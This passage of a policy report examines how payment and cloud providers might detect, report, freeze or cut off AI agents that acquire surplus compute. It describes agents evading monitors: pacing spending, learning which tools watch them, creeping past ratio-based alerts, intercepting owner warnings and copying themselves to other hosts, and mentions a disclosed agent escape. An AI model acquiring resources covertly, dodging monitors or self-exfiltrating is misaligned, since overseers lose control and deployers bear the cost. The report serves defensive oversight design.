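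How useful the reports seem depends on what one counts. *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, found that banks and other businesses had filed some kind of report on the main subject in 88.6% of the investigations opened by the criminal branch of the tax agency, the IRS. Only 11.7% of investigations began with such a report. When the IRS (2026) published these figures, the branch's chief said the data was often the first sign that something was wrong. The 11.7% figure suggests that investigators more often use the data to build a case they already have.

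Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, instead counts how many filings led to investigations, and estimates that 28.7 million filings led to about 275 IRS investigations. This comparison is too harsh, because the 275 appears to include only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, while 21.5 million of the filings were routine reports of large cash transactions. Counting only the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the estimate is one investigation per 17,500 reports, and the IRS is only one of the agencies that use them. Still, there isn't enough data to settle the argument. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN little information about how they used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

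Inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold catch more transactions over time, as happened with the cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to look up only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation. The higher threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. A fixed dollar limit on agents' computing could have the opposite problem and catch less over time, because an agent could buy more and more below the limit as computing prices fell.

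### The 95% that everyone quotes

Many articles say that about 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, but it is hard to find out who measured this. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* gives a range of 90% to 95% and credits an unnamed PwC report. Sudan's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* credits a similar figure to a legal journal, Global Investigations Review. Retail Banker International remarks that the number "keeps popping up". Facctum lists 85% to 95% as a "verified range" and describes its source as "widely cited".

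The figure may be about right for banks. At the 19 banks in the survey, the number of reports was only 4% of the number of alerts, which would leave about 96% of alerts without a report. But an alert that an analyst dismisses isn't necessarily false, and the figure is not a sound basis for predicting how a detector would perform on AI agents. Anyone who quotes it should be able to say which alerts it covers, which country and year they come from, and what made an alert count as false.

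### Other reasons for a spike

Even an alert that correctly detects a surplus doesn't show who or what caused it. Several ordinary explanations can produce the same bill as an agent that is acquiring resources on its own account:

| Explanation | Record to check | What it should show if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Business growth | Orders or invoices in a system the agent can't edit | Work has grown in line with spending |
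| Changed task | Signed versions of the stated task | The deployer changed the task before the purchases |
| Software loop | The cloud account's activity log | The same request many times, with nothing using the results |
| Stolen credentials | Sign-ins and use of access keys | An unfamiliar machine made requests that are missing from the agent's log |
| Deployer ordered the expansion | The deployer's dated instructions | An earlier instruction covers these purchases |
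| More computing for the same work | The model and settings in the usage records | Tokens per job rose when the deployer changed them |

Suppose the invoice agent's monthly bill doubles from $1,550 to $3,100. Its baseline formula gives a $3,100 bill for about 4,070 invoices. If the agent still processed 2,000, growth in invoice volume can't explain the increase.

The last explanation in the table is easy to overlook. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If the invoice agent's deployer made a similar change, the bill could reach $3,800 at the same token price without any new work or unwanted purchase.

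A loop and a theft should both be fairly easy to recognise from logs. The DN42 agent's repeated copies of the same servers suggested a loop, although the agent had also initially chosen far too many servers. In a theft, the agent's own log should not contain the extra requests, unless the thief gained control of the agent.

The deployer's instructions are harder to judge because the deployer may have a reason to lie about them. It can blame the agent to get a refund on a huge bill, or say it approved everything to avoid an investigation. A statement written after the purchase is therefore weak evidence, whether it claims or denies approval. Srivastava and Paul expect false claims that an agent acted without permission to become the main kind of fraud wherever customers can reverse payments, because nothing currently records what the customer delegated. Signed mandates like those in AP2 could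 help if the deployer signed them before the purchase.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest that analysts use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a CIA method that involves listing the possible explanations and looking for evidence that contradicts each one. Some explanations can be true together. For example, one interviewee expected many cases in which a person sets a broad task and the agent carries it out by methods nobody authorised. Another pointed out that people can pose as agents. Humans seem to have been behind many accounts on a social network built for AI agents.

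Ruling out every explanation in the table wouldn't prove that the agent was acquiring resources for its own purposes, since the table could be missing another innocent explanation, such as a billing error. Better evidence would be a record in the agent's log of it deciding to buy a server when no instruction covered the purchase, followed by use of the server for something outside the task.

### What the interviewees trusted

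Bollinger and colleagues concluded from their interviews that a rogue agent's use of compute is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. Cloud services carry a lot of this traffic, and a capable agent could use the same administrative tools as a systems engineer. One software engineer they interviewed thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people. The engineer recommended monitoring agents the same way as human attackers and focusing on whether what they produce is harmful.

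The interviewees disagreed about anomaly detection, which is software that looks for anything unusual. A security engineer who had worked on it for years said "we never really succeeded at that", and had found that patterns written by people who knew the threat worked better. An AI safety researcher thought anomaly detection was the best available way to find a threat nobody had seen before. Both could be right, because the best available method can still work poorly, so the researcher's view gives a supplier little reason to rely on it.

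A cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The reasoning is that an agent that depends on a leading model has to contact one of a few providers whenever it needs output. But so much ordinary software does this too that investigators can infer little from the amount of traffic unless its scale or timing is extraordinary. Monitoring this traffic is therefore better for finding agents than for identifying which ones acquire too much. It also misses an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

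The three people interviewed about agents' behaviour considered output the most reliable sign of an AI. They would look for work that goes far beyond what the task requires, or for great skill applied to a trivial goal. For example, a human attacker might disguise one function in a program, while an AI might disguise the entire program. They considered timing the least reliable sign. One agent was active on a code repository for 56 hours without a break, which no human could manage, but someone could easily tell the next agent to work only during office hours.

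Buying far more than the job needs is the equivalent of excessive output in purchase records, which is a reason to compare purchases with a stated task. But DN42 shows that an agent may overbuy because it has misjudged the job. The interviews are also weak evidence, because only three people discussed behaviour and four discussed infrastructure, and none knew of a confirmed case of a rogue agent on which to base their answers. The interviews took place before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape.

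### What a clean record shows

A detector can also miss an agent that would acquire as much as it could. Suppose two agents each have a budget of $50 a month. One needs a single server and would never rent another, while the other would rent as many as it could pay for. Their bills are identical as long as both stay within the budget.

The second agent might also hold back because someone is watching. Bollinger and colleagues expect a capable agent to pace its activity and use legitimate-looking cover. The cybersecurity director thought an agent inside an institution would first find out which security tools were monitoring it. A supplier's records might then show good behaviour for as long as the agent thought the supplier would notice misbehaviour.

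How reassuring a clean record is depends on how likely a bad agent would have been to reveal itself. Suppose 1% of agents would stockpile resources if they could. If such an agent had a 50% chance of revealing itself each month, a year without an alert would practically rule it out. If the chance were only 2% a month, because the agent was small or cautious, most of these agents would still have a clean record after a year:

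0.98¹² ≈ 78%

(0.01 × 0.78) ÷ (0.01 × 0.78 + 0.99) ≈ 0.8%

The year of good behaviour would lower the estimate only from 1% to 0.8%.

An agent could also raise the baseline gradually. If an alert triggers only when spending reaches 1.2 times the previous month's, an agent that spends 15% more each month will never trigger it, but after a year it will be spending more than five times its original amount. A baseline tied to the number of invoices doesn't have this weakness.

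Clean records also go out of date. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning while in use could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour. They say most current models don't learn this way, but a change of model can have the same effect, so a supplier should at least start a new record after each change.

### Testing a detector

Bollinger and colleagues want researchers to run agents in controlled environments and see which signals reveal them. A payment or cloud company could run a similar test in which a regulator or outside tester opens accounts that acquire too many resources in known ways, without telling the company's analysts which accounts they are. The tester should also open innocent accounts that grow quickly, change their task or get stuck in a loop, because a detector that flags all of those isn't much use.

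If the planted accounts have anything else in common, such as the same opening date, the detector might learn to recognise them by that. Srivastava and Paul checked their benchmark for this problem by training a classifier on irrelevant features, such as session length, and confirming that it couldn't pick out any type of fraud. They also included a kind of fraud that none of their detectors could observe. The detectors flagged it no more often than they flagged honest sessions, so they weren't relying on an accidental clue.

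The test also needs enough accounts. Srivastava and Paul would need 97 examples of each type of fraud, about three times as many as they had, to reduce the margin of error on their detection rates to 10 percentage points.

Companies could also replay real incidents by feeding old logs into the detector in their original order. With the DN42 logs, for instance, a tester could measure how much the agent had spent before the first alert. The tester should also run the detector with the same settings on ordinary customers' logs from the same day, since a detector could catch a known incident just by flagging nearly everything. Replays can't show how well the detector would do against an agent that behaves in a new way or adapts to it.

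A detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. Srivastava and Paul's detectors caught 26% of the fraud when allowed to flag up to 1% of honest traffic, and 69% when allowed to flag up to 20%. A company should publish both rates, along with the number of accounts tested and how long the alerts took. It can keep its exact thresholds secret so that agents can't plan around them.

A perfect score on a small test can be misleading too. One of Srivastava and Paul's detectors raised no false alarms on 80 harmless pieces of reasoning, which they reported as a false alarm rate of up to 3.8%. The usual rule is that after *n* trials with no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 3 ÷ *n*. For half the alerts in the million-account example to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.009% of innocent accounts. To confirm a rate that low, a tester would have to run the test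 on about 33,000 innocent accounts without a false alarm. A large cloud provider has enough customers for that, but it would first have to be sure that they were innocent.

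## Acting on an alert: who may report, freeze or refuse service

A supplier can rarely be sure before it acts. If a hosting company waits for proof that the shop's agent is buying servers for a purpose of its own, the agent may have all the servers it wants by then. If the company closes the account at the first alert, it will probably shut down an honest shop. There are several options in between, listed here from mildest to most severe:

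| Response | Payment company in the US | Cloud provider in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the deployer | May ask about a payment | May ask what the servers are for |
| Require fresh approval | May make the cardholder confirm a payment | May hold back a higher quota until the owner confirms |
| Cap spending | May lower a limit or decline payments | May refuse a higher quota or restrict part of the account |
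| Report to an authority | Banks and some others must report certain suspicions | No general duty, and some legal limits |
| Suspend | May block a card or account under its contract | May suspend on the grounds in its contract |
| Terminate | May usually close an account with notice | May usually close an account with notice |

Asking the customer about an alert is easy and will clear up many innocent cases, provided that the question reaches a human. Google Cloud sends its warnings to the email address used to create the project. An agent that runs a shop may well read that inbox, and could answer the warning or delete it. The supplier needs a contact that the agent can't use, such as the owner's own phone. Requests for fresh approval should go to the same contact. Approval also becomes less reliable when it is requested repeatedly, because people check an agent's work less carefully as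 it proves useful, as Bollinger and colleagues found.

A cloud provider relies mainly on its contract for harsher responses, such as suspending service. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) reserves the right to suspend all or part of a customer's service immediately upon notice. The grounds include a security risk, possible fraud, possible harm to other customers, unpaid bills and a material breach of the agreement. Buying more than a task needs is not a listed ground, so an agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody could rent a hundred unnecessary servers without giving AWS an obvious reason to suspend it.

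Evading a quota is different because the agreement forbids customers from using the service in a way intended to exceed usage limits, and makes them responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, authorised or not. If the shop's agent opened extra accounts to get round a limit, AWS could treat that as the shop's breach, even if the owner didn't know.

AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with a government request. An agency might therefore only need to ask AWS to close a runaway agent's account, but it would first have to find out about the agent.

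If the deployer buys through a reseller, the reseller may decide whether to suspend service. Google Cloud lets resellers suspend their own customers and makes the resellers responsible for explaining why. A reseller may know more about the customer than Google does but less about what the servers are doing.

### Who receives a report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires banks to report suspicious payments, including those a customer only attempts. A declined $6,000 payment to a cloud company could therefore count. The duty also covers unexplained payments that are unusual for the customer, so a bank could report an agent's strange purchases without deciding whether they involved a crime.

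The bank usually has 30 days to file the report with FinCEN, but gets up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect, which might well happen if an agent paid from an account opened under a false name. In urgent cases, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It must keep the supporting records for five years. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report, including by a customer who turns out to be innocent. Money services businesses, such as money transmitters, have a similar duty and protection, but with a threshold of $2,000 instead of $5,000, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*.

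A report doesn't by itself stop a payment, but British rules can delay one. A British bank that suspects it is handling criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed, and generally has to hold the payment for up to seven working days while it waits. This would slow an agent down only if the money came from crime.

The ban on telling the customer about a report works poorly when an AI agent made the payments. It makes sense when the customer is the suspect, but an agent's deployer may be the victim and is usually the person best placed to switch the agent off. A bank can still ask the deployer about the payments, as long as it doesn't reveal that it has filed a report.

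Cloud providers have no equivalent general reporting duty. Their clearest duty concerns child sexual abuse material, which US providers must report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. AWS's use policy allows but doesn't require it to report violations to law enforcement, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

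The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. It makes exceptions when the customer consents, when the provider is protecting its own rights or property, and in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. AWS could probably report a customer who was defrauding it. Reporting a surplus that the customer had paid for in full would fit none of these exceptions unless the customer had agreed to such reports in advance, perhaps because an insurer required it.

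It is also unclear who would receive the report. FinCEN deals with financial crime. Voluntary reports under the proposed Cloud Security Act would go to the Commerce Department, but would cover only misuse by foreign adversaries. California requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and the European Union requires them to report to its AI Office. Both rules apply to the developer, which may never see the servers that an agent rents.

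Bollinger and colleagues propose a new international monitoring body, independent of AI companies and any single government, which philanthropists could fund at first. National AI safety institutes would help it get access to private data. Being outside government would give the body a legal advantage, because the Stored Communications Act does not stop providers from sharing customer records (as opposed to the content of messages) with private organisations, though contracts and privacy laws might. The body could not close accounts itself, so it would depend on the provider or a government to act on its findings.

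### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers should help to enforce AI rules, much as airlines check passengers and banks check payments. They propose four roles:

| Role | What the provider would do | Position in the US in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, data and data centres from theft and attack | Largely commercial practice |
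| Record keeper | Keep records of who uses how much compute | Identity rules proposed in 2024, apparently never adopted |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and what kind of computing they do | Ownership checks expected for large-scale compute under the November export rule |
| Enforcer | Slow, pause or cut off customers who break the rules | Mostly left to contracts |

The roles build on one another. A record keeper stores what it already measures. A verifier compares those records with what the customer has declared. For example, if a customer said it was training several small models, the provider would check that it wasn't training one large one. An enforcer could then ask for an explanation, reduce the customer's capacity, stop one job or close the account. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate, partly because a provider might have to act on information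 from the police that it could not have found itself.

In 2024 they judged record keeping and closing accounts to be highly feasible, but not stopping a particular model, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. This is a serious limit on enforcement against agents, since one of their own examples is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. If such a system were running in the same account as the shop's website, the provider could shut down individual machines, but it couldn't tell from billing records which of them held a copy.

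The legal authority that Heim and colleagues described was also narrow. Beyond the 2021 order's measures against abusive foreign customers, the government had no explicit power to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model, and nothing covered risks from domestic developers. They wanted new legislation with a process for appeals. Since then, the US has lost the training reports they hoped to build on and gained stricter checks on who ultimately uses large numbers of chips. Neither change requires a provider to stop a small agent.

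### Too little action, or too much

A provider earns money from every unnecessary server that somebody pays for, and Google Cloud's terms reflect this. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that Google Cloud expanded its grounds for suspension in September to include customers who pay in arrears and whom it reasonably considers a non-payment risk. Google can also charge for a full month if it finds "Customer Malfeasance", which includes attempts to get round usage limits. A provider with these terms has good reason to look for agents that won't pay, but little reason to look for agents that are paying for servers nobody needs.

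Strict providers may also lose customers to lax ones. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, risky projects will move to places with less scrutiny, and they recommend international standards. They also worry that a provider with close ties to AI companies, such as Google, which develops AI itself, may profit from overlooking a problem. To counter this, they suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers.

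The opposite danger is that providers act too quickly, since the contract makes a mistake cheap for them. AWS's agreement excludes liability for lost profits and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. For a shop that pays $60 a month, the cap is:

12 × $60 = $720

If AWS wrongly suspended the shop in the week before Christmas, the shop could lose far more than that in sales and recover none of it under the agreement.

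Larger customers can at least embarrass a provider publicly. In June 2026 Railway, which hosts other companies' applications, blamed Google Cloud for wrongly suspending its account and causing a major outage (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). Suspending a platform like Railway can also take down its customers' services, even though those customers didn't set off an alert.

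In an earlier case, Google gave a customer three business days to resolve a violation before deleting the project. The customer complained, asking what would have happened if the cardholder had been on leave. According to 9to5Google, Google responded by ending automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who paid offline and adding a second human review for some others. The second review probably prevents some mistakes, but it also gives a fast agent more time to act.

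Banks sometimes close accounts by category instead of judging each customer, a practice called "de-risking". In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home, and had to go to court to keep its account temporarily. In 2023 the US Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in such decisions. Small money-transfer companies and charities working in dangerous places were among the most affected, because they brought in little revenue and cost a lot to check.

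The arithmetic would be similar for small deployers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer paying $60 a month earns the provider $6 of monthly profit, and that reviewing an alert takes half an hour at $60 an hour. One review would cost $30, or five months' profit. If the law also fined providers for every bad agent they missed, many would find it cheaper to ban small customers' agents. As with the Canadian banks' blocks on personal agents, the agents that remained would be harder to monitor, and some deployers would move to a seller that doesn't ask about agents.

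A rule could reduce this pressure by protecting providers that investigate in good faith, as well as those that report. Banks have a related protection, which the U.S. Code (2020) lists as a safe harbor for "keep open directives". Law enforcement can ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open, usually so that investigators can watch it, and the bank isn't penalised for agreeing. Keeping an agent's account open would be riskier because the agent could use the time to copy itself elsewhere. The provider could lower that risk by first cutting off the machines' outgoing connections, though a capable agent might notice.

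### Privacy, competition and appeals

A deployer may reasonably object to suppliers studying its business. Amazon sells goods as well as cloud services, so a shop that declared its agent's task and monthly orders to AWS would be giving useful information to a competitor. Governments might want the information too. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law can make companies assist the country's intelligence services. Foreign customers may therefore prefer providers that know less about them.

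Providers can reduce the intrusion on privacy by relying on metadata, such as chip-hours and network volume, instead of reading customers' files. But metadata can still reveal a product launch or a failing business, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data. They would limit monitoring to the few companies that use enough compute to build frontier models. Their example threshold is equivalent to about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days, so it protects privacy by leaving out small agents, as Egan and Heim's threshold does.

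AWS doesn't need a warrant to look at its own billing records, because warrants protect customers against demands from the government. Its agreement is stricter about content, which AWS promises to access only to run the service or comply with the law. Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers inspect selected logs only when several signals coincide, such as a spike in computing and a classifier's warning about dangerous content. If a verified customer's legitimate work explained the activity, the provider would not look further. They question whether providers could monitor content at the necessary scale legally and profitably.

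An independent reviewer could ease the competition problem by holding the stated task and telling AWS only whether the shop's usage fits it. Special hardware might eventually let a customer prove facts about its computing without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this in commercial use. Neither arrangement would make the judgement itself more accurate. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

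A wrongly accused customer needs a way to appeal. Google Cloud lets customers appeal and asks them what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. In a forum post, *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the owner of an events app denied mining cryptocurrency but couldn't investigate because the suspension had also blocked access to the project's logs. A provider could avoid this by stopping the machines but still letting the owner read the logs. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down running work, and Google marks the project for deletion after more than nine months. An owner who can reach the evidence therefore normally has time to export it.

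### One alert over a weekend

Spending can rise sharply before anyone has read an appeal. In *Appeal — GCP Project bibi-3817.. suspended after API key abuse* (2026), an independent developer describes how the use of a stolen key raised spending from at most $5 a day to about $1,924 overnight. An agent with its owner's credentials could increase spending just as quickly.

Suppose the shop's agent starts renting machines at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Each has eight H100 chips and costs $20 an hour. The agent adds one every hour until it reaches its quota of ten, after which it spends $200 an hour. For the first ten hours, the total after *n* hours is:

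$20 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

| Time | What happens if nobody intervenes | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6:05 p.m. | The activity log shows the first machine | About $2 |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | The agent starts its fifth machine | $200 |
| Saturday, 4 a.m. | All ten machines are running | $1,100 |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | The first charges may only now appear in the billing data | $3,900 |
| Saturday, 11:30 p.m. | Spending passes the bank's $5,000 reporting threshold | $5,000 |
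| Monday, 9 a.m. | The owner reads the provider's email | $11,700 |

The bank may not know that its threshold has been passed, because AWS normally bills monthly, though AWS can bill sooner if it suspects fraud or non-payment. If the charge reached the bank on Monday morning and looked suspicious, the bank would have another 30 days to report it. Ten machines running throughout those 30 days would cost a further $144,000. The bank would probably decline the payment long before then, but the agent would already have used the machines.

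The provider could act at 6:05 p.m. if it knew that the shop's task needed only one small server. Its choices have very different costs:

- It could email the owner and wait. The agent would spend $11,700 by Monday morning.
- It could block further machines until the owner approved them. The first machine would run for 63 hours and cost $1,260.
- It could pause the new machine and leave the website running. The computing would cost about $2, and an honest video project would lose a weekend.
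- It could suspend the whole account. The computing would again cost about $2, but the shop would be offline until Monday, and probably longer. Google answers most appeals within two business days, so an owner who appealed on Monday morning might wait until Wednesday.

Pausing the new machine is the best first step here. It stops the spending as quickly as suspending the account would, and the provider can undo the pause with little harm if the owner explains. An automatic rule could pause the machine without waiting for an analyst, while a person decides whether to suspend the account or report it. The provider should also phone the owner that evening.

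Even five minutes may be too long if the agent is trying to copy itself to another hosting company. At one gigabit per second, a machine can send about 37 gigabytes in that time, enough for the agent's instructions, its memory and a small open-weight model. Once the other company has a copy, the first provider can't stop the agent by closing the shop's account.
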